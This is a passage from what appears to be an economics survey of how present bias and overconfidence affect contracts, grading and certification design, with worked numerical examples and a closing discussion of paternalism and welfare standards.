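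In their example, a naive customer with β = 0.5 has an income of 1 to spend over three periods, and his utility in each period is the square root of what he spends. A firm takes over his income and gives him 0.30 in the first period. In the second, he can either take nothing and receive 1.85 in the third, or take 0.30 and receive 0.09 in the third. When he signs, he expects to wait for the 1.85, but in the second period he takes the 0.30. The firm pays him 0.68 in all and keeps 0.32. The 1.85 plays the same role as the career that the worker in Englmaier and colleagues' model always plans to take up.

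Competing firms would have to return that profit to him. In a longer contract, he also postpones the sacrifice every period, so his spending matches his long-run preferences until the last period, when he runs short. The last period matters less as the contract gets longer, and Gottlieb and Zhang prove that the welfare loss from present bias shrinks towards zero. Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023) later corrected the paper in *Corrigendum*, but the conclusion about the timing of spending over long horizons survived.

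The result holds only if firms know how biased each customer is and customers deal with only one firm at a time. Most importantly here, it fails for contracts about effort. In these contracts, the firm offers a plan in which the agent does all the work very soon, and the agent keeps putting some of it off by a day. He puts off work until an extra hour today feels as bad as β times an extra hour tomorrow. If the marginal cost of effort is proportional to the hours worked and β is 0.8, he works about 25% longer each day than the day before. Someone with ten hours of work over ten days would do 0.3 hours on the first day and 2.2 on the last, and the work would be 38% more unpleasant in total than if he did an hour a day. A longer contract doesn't remove this loss, because he postpones work throughout.

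### When patience varies at random

Chatterjee and Garrett show that penalties for taking money early can arise even when customers make no mistakes, so these penalties don't by themselves show that firms are exploiting naive customers. In their model, borrowers are time-consistent, but their patience changes at random from one period to the next.

Suppose that in any period a borrower has a three in four chance of weighting the next period's utility at 0.4 of today's, and a one in four chance of weighting it at 0.9. If he chooses between 50 units of utility today and 100 tomorrow, he takes the 50 whenever he is impatient, because the 100 is then worth 40 to him. If both dates are further away, he uses the average weight of 0.525, so the 100 is worth 52.5 against 50, and he prefers to wait. An observer would often see him plan to wait and then change his mind, even though he had predicted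 his behaviour correctly.

In equilibrium, lenders let borrowers who may become impatient take money early on worse terms, even when the borrowers know the exact probability. Without this penalty, an impatient borrower would pay nothing for taking money early, and the contract couldn't benefit him as much when he is patient. Borrowers in Chatterjee and Garrett's model often spend too late, whereas naive present-biased borrowers usually spend too early. When borrowers' beliefs are correct, a regulator facing the same constraints as the lenders can't make the borrowers better off, so a regulator who saw only the penalties couldn't tell whether to intervene.

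### Agents who trust their evidence too much

An agent can also judge his effort correctly but be wrong about what it achieves. In *Imposing commitment to rein in overconfidence in learning*, Fernandez, Mayskaya and Nikandrova (2024) study an agent who gathers evidence before answering a yes-or-no question for a principal. He thinks the evidence is more precise than it is. He bears the cost of the research, and the principal cares only about whether the answer is right.

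His overconfidence affects how long he works in three ways. Each hour of research seems to teach him more, which encourages him to continue. He also thinks he already knows a lot, which encourages him to stop. And he mistakes chance fluctuations in the evidence for real information, so he becomes sure of the answer sooner than he expected.

The principal can avoid the third effect by making the agent fix the length of the research in advance. Suppose that ten hours of research would lead to the right answer 84% of the time, that a right answer is worth 1 to the agent, and that each hour lowers his payoff by 0.004. The overconfident agent believes the evidence is four times as precise as it is.

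| Agent | Stops when he likes: average hours | Stops when he likes: right answers | Fixes the hours in advance: hours | Fixes the hours in advance: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 18 | 98% | 24 | 94% |
| Overconfident | 4 | 79% | 11 | 86% |

The agent with accurate beliefs does better with flexibility, because he can stop early when the evidence is clear and continue when it isn't. The overconfident agent expects to need an average of 6.5 hours if he can stop when he likes, but he feels certain after about four. He needs a commitment because, unlike a procrastinator, he would otherwise stop too soon.

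If the cost of research is high enough, the principal may prefer to hire the overconfident agent. At a cost of 0.2 an hour, both agents do very little research. The overconfident agent is right 57% of the time when his hours are fixed in advance, compared with 56% for an agent with accurate beliefs on a flexible contract, which lets him stop when he likes. Fernandez and colleagues prove that hiring the overconfident agent is never best under the flexible contract.

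### Agents who overrate their chances

Pay for performance also depends on what the worker thinks his effort will achieve. Suppose a project succeeds 60% of the time if he tries hard and 40% if he doesn't, and trying hard costs him 1. To get him to try, the firm must pay a bonus for success of at least 5, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. If he believes the chances are 80% and 50%, a bonus of 3.33 is enough, but trying hard then raises his expected pay by only 0.67, less than the effort costs him. If he believes the chances are 80% and 70%, he thinks he will probably succeed even without trying hard, so the firm must offer 10.

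Foschi and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers*, find similar effects in jobs where nobody can measure success objectively. The firm and the worker each form a private opinion of the work, and pay depends on what they report. When a worker overestimates his chance of success, the firm may gain at his expense, but his mistake never benefits them both.

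The firm and the worker can both gain if the worker overrates the accuracy of his own opinion of his work. When pay depends on the firm's opinion of the work, the firm could save money by calling good work unacceptable. To keep the firm honest, the contract makes disagreements costly to it, and some of what it pays doesn't reach the worker. A worker who trusts his own judgement too much expects to agree with the firm more often than he will. If this bias is strong enough, the firm does best by paying him more when the two opinions match and less when it approves of work that he considered unacceptable.

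Foschi and Santos-Pinto suggest that this may be why some company boards consider a chief executive's self-appraisal when setting his pay. If a worker's bias is moderate, the firm wastes less money on disagreements and pays him more on average than it would pay an unbiased worker. If his bias is stronger, the firm promises him more of his pay for agreements that won't happen, and he earns less.

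## How does the bias enter models of certification and grading?

A gym can offset its members' reluctance by changing the price of a visit. A school usually can't pay students for learning or fine them for idling, and a certifier often has to charge the same fee whatever the result, but both can choose what to tell the market. A rating scheme is a published rule that turns an agent's quality into a grade or certificate, which employers or buyers see and reward. If students study too little because they give the effort too much weight, a school might get them to study more by changing what it reports.

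*Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao 2024) models this choice. Each student privately knows his ability θ and chooses a quality q, which here means how much he learns. Reaching q costs him c(q)/θ, so a more able student has a lower cost of learning the same amount. The school observes q and awards a grade by a rule it announced beforehand. Employers see only the grade and pay each student the quality they expect from someone with that grade. The school can't make payments that depend on the result.

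Full revelation means the school reports quality, q, exactly. Employers then pay q, and a student with ability θ maximises q − c(q)/θ. With c(q) = q²/2 he chooses q = θ, so a student with an ability of 1 learns 1 unit, earns 1 and bears an effort cost of 0.5.

The school can get him to learn more by failing everyone below 1.5, even though every bit of extra learning already raises his wage. Employers pay nothing for a fail, because a student who is going to fail has no reason to learn anything. He then chooses between learning 0 and 1.5. Learning 1.5 is worth 1.5 − 1.5²/2 = 0.375 to him, so he learns 50% more than before, though he preferred the old scheme. He would meet any standard up to 2, where the cost of effort equals the wage. A student with an ability of 0.7 will go no higher than 1.4, so he learns nothing with a standard of 1.5, although he would have learned 0.7 under full revelation.

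Full revelation is best if the school wants exactly what its students want. A minimum standard is worth considering only if the school wants students to learn more than they would choose to.

### Where procrastination comes in

Xiao's November 2024 version gives several reasons why a principal might want more. The parents who pay the fees may count only part of the student's effort, or other people may benefit from what he learns. The student may also procrastinate and overestimate the cost of learning, for which Xiao cites DellaVigna and Malmendier. The September 2026 version no longer cites them, but it keeps the school's objective and proves more about it.

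Citing DellaVigna and Malmendier for an overestimated cost of effort requires an extra step, because the gym members in their model know how unpleasant a visit is. Since the benefit comes later, they only act as if they overestimated the effort by a factor of 1/β. Students also study before they earn the wage, so the same equivalence applies to them.

Xiao doesn't write out the link, but it is short. Suppose a student acts as if learning q costs him c(q)/θ, and the true cost is a share β of that. A benevolent school, meaning one that wants what is best for the student at the true cost, maximises

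q − βc(q)/θ

In one of Xiao's examples, the principal maximises q − αc(q)/θ, where α is the share of the student's cost that she takes into account. A principal who takes into account the full cost to biased students faces the same problem, with α = β. A school that cares fully about its students and knows that their β is 0.83 should therefore choose the same grading rule as a school that ignores 17% of the costs of unbiased students.

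In this version of the model, θ is the ability that a student's choices reveal. A student who acts as if his ability were 1 really has an ability of 1/0.83, or 1.20, and would do best to learn 1.20 units. So far, the result is the same whether he is present-biased or mistaken about the cost. He chooses only once, so the model does not cover endless delay.

### How high should the standard be?

Suppose abilities θ are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with c(q) = q²/2 as before. The school uses a minimum standard with disclosure, which the literature calls lower censorship. It reports a student's exact quality if that quality is at least s, and otherwise gives a fail. Students with ability below s raise their quality to s, and the others choose quality θ, as they would have anyway. Nobody drops out as long as s is no higher than 2.

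The school has to weigh what the students at the standard gain and lose when it raises s a little. They make up a share s − 1 of the class, so their wages rise at the rate s − 1. The true marginal cost for each of them is αs/θ, which adds up to αs ln s over abilities from 1 to s. The best standard makes these equal, so that

(1 − 1/s)/ln s = α

At s = 2 the left-hand side is about 0.72. For any α below that, the school keeps the standard at 2, because a higher one would make the weakest students give up. The table shows the results for several degrees of bias, with the welfare loss measured at true costs. Average quality under full revelation is 1.50 in every row.

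| β | Best standard | Average quality with it | Ideal average quality | Share of the welfare loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.11 | 1.51 | 1.58 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 1.24 | 1.53 | 1.67 | 11% |
| 0.83 | 1.47 | 1.61 | 1.81 | 22% |
| 0.72 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.08 | 51% |

These gains are modest. With β = 0.83, the bias reduces students' surplus by 2.9%, and the best standard recovers less than a quarter of that loss. If the true average β is nearer 0.95, as the corrected estimates for effort suggest it might be, the standard has almost no effect.

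A single standard helps so little because it can't suit everyone. With β = 0.83 and a standard of 1.47, it affects students as follows:

| Ability | Share of students | Effect of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.04 | 4% | Learn far more than is ideal and end up worse off |
| 1.04 to 1.22 | 18% | Learn more than is ideal but are better off than before |
| 1.22 to 1.47 | 25% | Move towards their ideal without passing it |
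| 1.47 to 2 | 53% | No change, so they still learn 17% too little |

The standard raises the weakest student from 1 to 1.47, past his ideal of 1.20, and his true surplus falls from 0.585 to 0.573. The standard doesn't help the abler half of the class, though their bias is just as strong.

On the day, every student who has to work harder thinks the standard has hurt him. A student with an ability of 1.2 thinks it makes him 0.03 worse off, when it really makes him 0.02 better off. If the school asked well in advance, a sophisticated present-biased student with that ability would welcome the standard, while a naive one would see no need for it. A student who overestimates the cost of effort would object at any date.

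In this example, a stronger bias always calls for a higher standard, and so for less information about the weaker students. Such results are hard to prove in general. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (Curello and Sinander, 2026) works out when a change in the designer's aims makes the best scheme more informative. The conditions are demanding, though some problems of designing quality ratings satisfy them.

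A school that cared only about average quality would set a standard of 2 for this class regardless of the bias. Every student would then learn 2 units, a third more than under full revelation. But with β = 0.83, each student's welfare loss would roughly double, from 0.026 to 0.054.

### Cheaper cures, where the school can use them

If the school could pay for results, it wouldn't need the standard. A prize of 0.20 for each unit of quality, on top of the wage, would lead every student to choose θ/0.83, his ideal. Xiao points out that the design of the rating no longer matters once payments can depend on the result, since such payments can provide any incentive a rating could.

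Letting students choose among several tests could also help. Xiao proves that such a menu adds nothing, but in that model a student has the same preferences when he picks a test as when he studies for it. A present-biased student's preferences change between the two. If each student named his own pass mark at the start of the year, and employers could see which mark he passed, a sophisticated student with a revealed ability of 1 would name 1.20. He would later reach it, because he would go as high as 2 to avoid a fail. If everyone did this, average quality would be the ideal 1.81.

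A naive student asked to choose his own pass mark would also choose his ideal, but one who overestimates the cost of effort would name the quality he would have chosen anyway. The scheme also relies on students knowing how their year will go. If they may fall ill or find the subject harder than expected, a self-chosen pass mark has the same drawback as the gym contracts, where many people missed their target and lost the money.

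### Pass/fail, exact marks or chance?

Most of the theory concerns a principal who wants the highest average quality and doesn't count the agents' costs. Her best policy depends on how ability is distributed.

Suppose a school reports quality exactly, except that it reports anything from 2.8 up to but not including 3.2 as 2.8. Nobody will choose 3, because it earns no more than 2.8. Students with abilities between 2.8 and 3 will choose 2.8 instead, and those with abilities between 3 and 3.2 will choose 3.2. The average drop in quality in the first group equals the average rise in the second, which is 0.1. So this gap in reported quality raises average quality if more students have abilities just above 3 than just below it, and lowers it if fewer do.

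Xiao builds the general results on this comparison:

- If abilities cluster around one common value, the best fixed rule is a minimum standard with disclosure, and students of the most common ability end up exactly at the standard.
- If higher abilities are always more common than lower ones, a pass/fail test is best. The pass mark is so high that even the ablest student has to learn more than he would under full revelation.
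- If higher abilities are always rarer, the standard should be low enough for everyone to meet. If some students also have almost no ability, no such standard exists and full revelation is best.
- If abilities cluster around two values, the school may need two standards, with grades such as high pass, low pass and fail.

In one of Xiao's illustrations of the last kind, abilities range from 0 to 5 and the standards are 2 and 4. Students with an ability below 1 learn nothing, those between 1 and 3 learn 2 units, those between 3 and 4 learn 4 units, and those above 4 learn as much as they would with exact marks.

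*Optimal Quality Certification* (Zapechelnyuk, 2020) had already shown that simple rules of this sort are best under standard assumptions. It treats certification as delegation, in which a principal limits the agent's options but lets the agent choose among them. When one grade covers a range of qualities, nobody does more than the minimum needed to earn it, so the grade in effect removes the higher qualities in the range. The paper's condition for pass/fail requires abilities to be fairly similar. With the quadratic cost used here, the most able agent can be at most twice as able as the least able. Xiao's result allows a much wider range of abilities if enough agents are near the top.

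These results do not carry over to a benevolent school. Suppose abilities run from 0.1 to 1 and are common in proportion to their level, so that 0.8 is twice as common as 0.4. The pass/fail test that maximises average quality has a pass mark of 1.15. About a third of the students fail, yet average quality rises from 0.67 to 0.78. But with β = 0.83 the students' true surplus falls by 22%, because some learn nothing and many others work far too hard. A benevolent school would set a standard of 0.15, which would affect about 1% of students, and would report everyone else exactly. A bias of this size therefore can't justify a demanding pass/fail exam here. The case for one has to rest on benefits to other people, such as a new doctor's patients.

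The school could also make grades partly random. It might usually report a weaker student's quality exactly, but sometimes give him a higher mark that abler students also receive. On average he then earns more than his quality is worth, so he is willing to meet a higher standard. But employers trust the high mark less, which hurts the ablest students and leads them to learn less.

In the 2024 version, Xiao thought that a standard that some students fail and others exceed was unlikely to be optimal once the school could use chance. The September 2026 version proves that such a standard is often optimal. It is enough that the distribution of abilities has a single peak and that, above the peak, each doubling of ability makes students rarer by at least as large a factor as the doubling before. Many familiar distributions meet this condition. Chance can help when the tail is heavier, with a few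 students of extraordinary ability. The newer proof also covers a school that counts only a share of its students' costs, so no random scheme could improve on the standards worked out above for abilities between 1 and 2.

Schools and certifiers may also use coarse grades for reasons unrelated to effort. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, consider a certifier who only wants to inform the public. If a modest product gets the same "pass" as a better one, its maker is more willing to pay for certification, and the public learns more from the extra participants than it loses from the coarser grades. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers themselves choose what to disclose, and that a social planner could do better with a higher standard. A pass/fail certificate alone is therefore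 not enough to conclude that its designer was trying to make people work harder.

### When effort only improves the odds

In Xiao's model, a student decides exactly how much he learns. In practice, he may study hard and get unlucky with the exam questions. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2020) studies ratings based on an indicator, such as an exam score, that depends partly on effort and partly on luck.

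Luck weakens the argument for a minimum standard. If effort alone determines quality, only students who did no work fail, so employers pay nothing to those who fail. If luck also matters, some students who fail did work, so employers pay something to those who fail. Failing then reduces a student's pay by less, and he has less reason to avoid it.

In a small example, students get a low, middle or high score, each about equally common. Employers pay wages of 0, 1 and 2 for these scores if the school reports them separately. If the school merges two scores into one grade, employers pay the average of the two wages. The table shows a student's incentive, measured as the rise in expected wage from a little more effort, for three kinds of work.

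| What more effort does to the chances of low, middle and high | Exact scores | Low and middle merged | Middle and high merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10, 0 and +10 percentage points | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| +5, −15 and +10 percentage points | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.075 |
| −15, +20 and −5 percentage points | 0.10 | −0.075 | 0.225 |

The first row is like ordinary study, which makes better scores more likely and worse ones less likely. Exact reporting gives the strongest incentive here, and Saeedi and Shourideh prove that this holds whenever higher scores are stronger evidence of effort. The second row is like an ambitious research project, in which effort makes both a breakthrough and a failure more likely. Merging the lower scores stops the market from punishing failures that effort helped to cause. The third row is like maintenance work, in which care makes both very high and very low scores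 less likely, so it helps to merge the higher scores and reveal the low ones.

Present bias doesn't change which column is best. If the wage comes later, the student multiplies every figure in the table by β, which leaves their order unchanged. So for ordinary study with a good deal of luck in the exam, a school that already publishes exact marks can't get more effort by switching to coarser grades. It would have to use something else, such as deadlines or prizes.

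Students can also raise their scores without learning much, for instance by practising old exam papers. Saeedi and Shourideh call this window dressing. They find that, under certain conditions, the school should then merge scores at one end of the scale and report the rest exactly. The choice of end depends largely on whether high or low scores reveal more about real work relative to window dressing.

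How much the agent controls the result also matters. *Designing Quality Certificates* (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2025) compares certificates for online sellers based on customers' reports with certificates based on records of what the sellers did. Customers' reports are closer to what buyers care about, but in theory they may discourage effort because they partly reflect things the seller can't control.

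Camboni and Carnehl combine evidence of input and output. An input test, which checks what people put in, encourages investment but guarantees nothing about the result. The best pass/fail test in their model lets a candidate pass either by reaching a high output threshold or by reaching a lower one and showing enough input. In a school, this might mean passing with 70% in the exam, or with 50% and a complete set of homework. They don't model procrastination, but if the homework has due dates, the second way to pass would also set interim deadlines.

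### When employers pay for ability

In the models so far, employers pay for what students learned. But employers may care more about students' ability and use the exam to judge it. Studying then signals ability, and part of its reward comes at the expense of other students.

Xiao also analyzes this case. Suppose that learning q costs a student q divided by his true ability, that some students have almost no ability, and that employers pay each student his expected ability. If nobody is biased and the school reports q exactly, a student with an ability of 2 learns 2 units. He bears a cost of 1 to earn 2 because employers would think he had less ability if he learned less.

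If every student in this example has a present bias of β = 0.83 and employers know it, everyone learns 17% less. Employers can still tell students apart, so a student with an ability of 2 still earns 2, but at a cost of only 0.83. The shared bias makes every student better off because it reduces wasteful competition. If the student with an ability of 2 were the only biased one, he would learn 1.38 units, employers would mistake his ability for 1.66, and he would lose 2.9% of his surplus. Each student would therefore gain from overcoming his own bias, even though all of them would be worse off if everyone did so.

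A school that valued only its students' welfare would therefore have no reason to make them all study more, but a teacher who values the knowledge itself would have one. Xiao finds that, when costs are proportional to q, exact reporting maximises learning if θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ) always rises with ability, where F(θ) is the share of students less able than θ and f(θ) is the density. This condition holds when abilities are evenly spread.

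*Optimal Grading* (Zubrickas, 2015) starts from the same conflict between teachers, who care about knowledge, and students, who want to look able. When employers can see how strictly a teacher grades, the best grading rule, under certain conditions, separates students by ability. But employers often know only roughly what a grade usually means, and then the teacher loses nothing by giving good grades.

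Suppose employers think a top grade means an ability of 2 and a bottom grade an ability of 1. Every student will then bear an effort cost of up to 1 to get the top grade. If learning q units costs a student of ability θ q²/(2θ), and abilities are spread evenly from 1 to 2, even the weakest student is willing to learn 1.41 units for it. A teacher can promise a top grade to everyone who learns 1.41 units, and every student will do so. Once employers notice that students with top grades have an average ability of only 1.5, the top grade is worth 0.5 more than the bottom one, and the weakest student will learn no more than 1 unit to get it.

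Zubrickas's full model produces the same pattern. Teachers give the better students the same top grade, employers gradually adjust, grades rise over time and students study less. So study time may fall because grades have become easier to earn and less valuable, even if students don't procrastinate more than before.

### Students who enrol and then fail

The models so far cover only how much students study. Often students must first decide whether to enrol, months before the hard work begins, and present bias and an overestimated cost of effort lead to different results in that decision.

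Suppose a professional exam has an entry fee of 0.2 and a pass mark of 3, set to protect the public. A pass is worth 3 and a fail is worth nothing. Revealed ability θ is again uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and β is 0.83. When it is time to study, learning the required amount feels as if it costs 3²/(2θ), so a candidate will do the work only if θ is at least 1.5.

| Candidate | Enrol | Pass | Enrol and fail |
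|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 67% | 50% | 17% |
| Sophisticated | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Overestimates the cost | 39% | 39% | 0% |

When a naive candidate enrols, he judges the work at its true cost and expects to do it. If his θ is between 1.33 and 1.5, he pays the fee and then finds that the studying isn't worth it. A quarter of naive entrants fail for this reason. A little self-knowledge doesn't prevent this, because candidates who believe that their β will be 0.96 also expect to do the work and enrol in exactly the same cases.

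People who overestimate the cost of effort make the opposite mistake. Everyone who enrols passes, but many who could have passed and benefited don't enrol. Two exam boards, one with a high failure rate and the other with few applicants, might have candidates who are equally reluctant to study. Accurate information about the workload could persuade more of the overestimators to enrol, but it wouldn't help the naive candidates, who already judge the workload correctly when they sign up.

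Naive candidates are harmed because the result is all-or-nothing. If the board reported quality exactly, a candidate with a θ of 1.4 would learn 1.4 units instead of none, and would gain 0.62 after paying the fee instead of losing 0.2. He would still learn less than he had intended. The board may not be able to use exact marks when the pass mark protects the public, but it could also offer a lower certificate.

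A board funded by entry fees has little reason to make such changes. In this example, naive candidates bring in a third more in fees than sophisticated ones, and all the extra money comes from people who will fail. Fees can distort ratings even when candidates foresee everything. In Xiao's model of a market that pays for ability, a certifier who cares only about fees gives every participant the same score, so nobody makes any effort.

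### Do stricter standards make people work harder?

The theory predicts that when a school raises its pass mark, students who were just below the new mark will work harder, much weaker students will give up, and the strongest students won't change. An average over the whole class could hide these differences. The natural test would be an experiment that assigned pass marks at random and followed students of different abilities.

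The evidence that Zubrickas cites is less direct. Babcock and Marks reported in 2011 that full-time students were spending less time studying, over a period in which average grades rose. This fits the idea that lenient grading reduces effort, but universities and their students also changed in many other ways over those years, and teachers may have become more lenient because students were doing less. Other studies found that professors grade more strictly in subjects with abler students, which supports Zubrickas's prediction about how teachers behave. It also means that a simple comparison between strict and lenient courses would confuse the effect of the grading standard with that of the students' ability.

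A 2023 article on certification thresholds at eBay found that consumers gained from stricter requirements mostly in markets with more complaints, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. One of the researchers, Xiang Hui, suggested that a ride-sharing platform might do better to lower its requirements, since passengers don't need a superstar driver and the platform mainly wants to exclude the worst ones. But a certified eBay seller can benefit from his badge with the next sale, while a student may wait years for the wage that his grade will bring. Pupils in Levitt and colleagues' experiments responded strongly to an immediate reward and hardly at all to a delayed one, so a standard that motivates sellers could motivate students much less.

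## By whose standard is the effort too low?

A school that sets a minimum standard may be correcting its students' bias, but it may have other reasons for wanting them to learn more. Xiao mentions schools that want better job placements or more tuition income, and regulators who want firms to improve their products for the sake of consumers.

Take a student who learns 1 unit under full revelation. A school might want him to learn 1.20 for any of these reasons:

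- He is present-biased with β = 0.83, and 1.20 is what he would have chosen well in advance.
- He has no bias, but each unit he learns is worth another 0.20 to other people, such as his future patients.
- He has no bias and nobody else benefits, but the school gains 0.20 from each unit through its reputation, and counts this alongside his own surplus.

In all three cases he learns 1 unit if left alone, and the school in the earlier grading example would set a standard of about 1.47.

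### Telling the motives apart

| Evidence | The agent is mistaken | Other people benefit | The principal benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| He chooses more effort when he decides well in advance | Yes, if he is present-biased | No | No |
| He chooses more effort once he knows its true cost | Yes, if he overestimated it | No | No |
| Outsiders gain from his extra effort | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| The principal would drop the rule if she stopped profiting from it | No | No | Yes |

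The agent's choices can reveal a mistake, but we can't tell from them whether the principal is helping other people or herself. That depends on who gains. It also helps to ask whether the rule would still be worth imposing if agents predicted their own behaviour correctly. A gym's automatic renewal fails this test, because fully sophisticated members would pay less to join. More than one reason can apply at once. For example, medical students may procrastinate, and their patients may also benefit from what they learn.

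Carrera and colleagues detect mistakes by comparing how people want to act, expect to act and actually act. What people want is the hardest to observe, so the researchers infer it from how much more people value an incentive than they expect to earn from it. On average, participants valued each additional visit they would make at $1.78. By the long-run standard, their estimated bias made them undervalue a visit by $4.39, so they seem to have recognised less than half of their bias.

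### Why should the plan overrule the choice?

Such measurements show what people wanted beforehand, but not whether that should count for more than what they choose later. O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that economists have no agreed standard, and argue for the long-run one. Applied to a principal who wants more effort, the argument needs four premises:

1. When all the consequences are in the future, the agent wants to do more work than he chooses on the day.
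2. Nothing he has learned in between explains the change.
3. His earlier preference is the better guide to what is good for him.
4. The principal knows enough about his bias to bring him closer to what he wanted.

The main reason to trust the agent's plan for how much to work on Wednesday is that it is the same on every earlier day. He wants to do less only when Wednesday comes.

Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, object that the β-δ model is equally consistent with the opposite interpretation, in which people are happiest living in the moment and over-intellectualise when they plan, so the plan may be the mistake. They prefer the neutral term "present focus" to "present bias". They also suspect that some economists favour the long-run standard out of "type-A paternalism", in which successful workaholics impose their own values on others.

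Regret doesn't settle the question either. *Anti-Anti-Anti-Paternalism* (2007) cites research in which people who had favoured the present regretted it soon afterwards, but after enough time the people with regrets were those who had favoured the future. We also can't settle it by asking the agent which of his preferences should win. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that he would have to answer before the work began, so his answer would be one more preference formed in advance.

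Whether the agent's effort is too low can depend on the standard used to judge it. In the earlier example with β = 0.83, making him do 1 unit of work instead of 0.83 raises his surplus by 0.0145 by the long-run standard, but makes him worse off by the same amount according to his preferences on the day.

Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, treats a person's present and future selves like separate people and asks whether the winners could compensate the losers. In this example, the later self gains 0.17 and the working self bears 0.156 in extra effort, so the later self could compensate the working self. This approach can justify banning a vice even for someone with no present bias, but only if that person can't borrow as much as they would like.

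The choice of standard matters much less when the delay is endless. The earlier naive agent with β = 0.8 has a task that costs 10, plus 1 for each day he leaves it. If he leaves it for thirty days, the total is 40, which feels like 32 on the first morning, so even by that morning's preferences he would rather have worked at once for 10. He waited only because he expected to do the task the next day. His later selves would also prefer to find it done.

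O'Donoghue and Rabin note that the long-run standard often agrees with the Pareto criterion, which approves a change only if it helps at least one of a person's selves and harms none. Preventing endless delay passes both tests, but making someone work longer in a single sitting fails the Pareto criterion because it harms the self who does the extra work. A principal therefore has a much stronger case for stopping repeated delay than for requiring longer hours.

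### Is the unpleasantness felt at work the true cost?

By the long-run standard, work is as unpleasant as it feels. A task that causes 10 units of disutility still counts as 10. The agent's only mistake, by this standard, is giving those 10 units too much weight relative to later benefits.

But he may have planned without knowing how unpleasant the work would be. Kaufmann's Anna, for example, would have gained nothing from being held to the plan she made while rested. People with projection bias have better information while working than while planning, and, as Strack and Taubinsky's objection suggests, people may also change their minds for good reasons nobody else can see.

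Rizzo and Whitman go further in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Rizzo and Whitman Response Part 1*, describing self-control as a negotiation between a desire to indulge and a desire to delay gratification, with no correct answer set in advance. Someone who breaks a plan may be discovering what he prefers, or that this kind of plan doesn't suit him. They concede that a person who keeps making and breaking the same plan may be failing to learn, but say they had seen no research on time preference that demonstrates this.

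Akerlof's account of putting off a task every morning for eight months fits that description, but one anecdote isn't much evidence. Andre and colleagues' survey of people who planned to leave a provider is stronger evidence, but they checked each plan only once, so the survey can't show whether people kept repeating the same mistake.

A principal could ask people to rate how the work felt, but Bernheim and Taubinsky doubt that such ratings can measure welfare as a whole. A student feels the effort this week and enjoys the wage years later, and he never experiences both at once. He may also change what he means by a rating of 4 out of 7. People also care about things besides their experiences. In one of Bernheim and Taubinsky's examples, a vegan cooks with olive oil even though she thinks butter tastes better and would soon forget having used it. Ratings can help correct a wrong forecast of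 how unpleasant work will be, but they can't show how much weight the unpleasantness should get.

### Respecting only choices that don't conflict

Bernheim and Rangel propose a standard that favours neither the plan nor the later choice. They count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. Suppose someone wants at least £10 for an hour of typing if he decides a week ahead, and at least £12 if he decides on the day. A job that pays more than £12 makes him better off, and one that pays less than £10 makes him worse off. If the job pays between £10 and £12, the standard doesn't rank taking it above or below turning it down.

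This standard also becomes less informative as the consequences get further away. Bernheim and Rangel prove that in the β-δ model, a later benefit counts as better only if it still looks better after the person discounts it by β for every period of waiting, rather than only once. This is because he might face a series of choices that each tempt him with something a little sooner. With daily periods, β = 0.95 and δ = 1, a benefit five days away keeps 77% of its weight, one thirty days away keeps 21%, and one a year away keeps almost nothing. The standard can therefore be used to classify some short-term procrastination as a mistake, but it is of little use for judging the effort of a student whose wage is years away.

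It is easier to judge whether the effort is too low if we can show that some of the choices were mistakes. Bernheim and Taubinsky call a choice a mistake if the person would choose differently in another situation and has misunderstood his options or their consequences, given the information he had. They count some choices by addicts as mistakes, citing evidence that drug-related cues make the brain exaggerate coming rewards, but they know of no comparable evidence for present bias in general. They argue that what others call weakness of will may only be a disagreement about what the person's goals should be.

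By this definition, the naive agent who never starts is mistaken, because he wrongly believes he will work tomorrow. An agent who overestimates the cost of effort when the facts are available to him is also mistaken. But a sophisticated agent who does 17% less than he once wanted is not mistaken.

Bernheim and Rangel also consider counting only choices that settle everything at once, and ignoring those made in stages. For ordinary decisions about lifetime spending, the best plan is then the one the person would choose at the start. If the first period is short, this is close to the long-run standard. But the earliest perspective prevails largely by default, because nobody can choose his past, and so later choices give no evidence of how he values it.

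### The critics of paternalism

In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden objects to the very search for true preferences. He argues that most behavioural welfare economics assumes an "inner rational agent" who would have consistent preferences if errors didn't get in the way. Sugden knows of no psychological basis for such an agent. What matters to people may depend on context as much as their choices do, so correcting their errors might not make their preferences consistent.

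According to Sugden, Cass Sunstein replies, roughly, that many errors are so obvious and harmful that we shouldn't wait for a definition of error before correcting them. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* similarly seeks a principle that people can accept even if they disagree about fundamentals. Sugden finds this frustrating because he thinks economists who recommend policies to correct errors should be able to explain what an error is.

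In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) looks for a standard that stays faithful to people's own concerns. As Sugden describes it, Thoma would ask what a person would prefer after well-informed reasoning that starts from their current interests. Sugden replies that those interests may be inconsistent. But he agrees with Thoma that it is implausible that people hold a hidden preference and act against it, unless their self-control fails. That exception covers many procrastinators, who know they meant to be working.

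Sugden prefers to judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people. Someone choosing a pension plan can want a larger pension without knowing how he will spend it. This standard seems to favour optional deadlines over compulsory ones, but it is less useful to a school that must publish one grading rule for everyone.

In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, Rizzo and Whitman (2009) set most of the philosophy aside and ask whether policymakers know enough to help. Policymakers would need to know people's true preferences, the size of each bias, how people already control themselves, how biases interact, whether outside help would weaken self-control, and how people differ. In *The Problematic Welfare Standards of Behavioral Paternalism*, Whitman and Rizzo (2015) add that even if inconsistent preferences were irrational, this wouldn't entitle a paternalist to decide which are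 the true ones.

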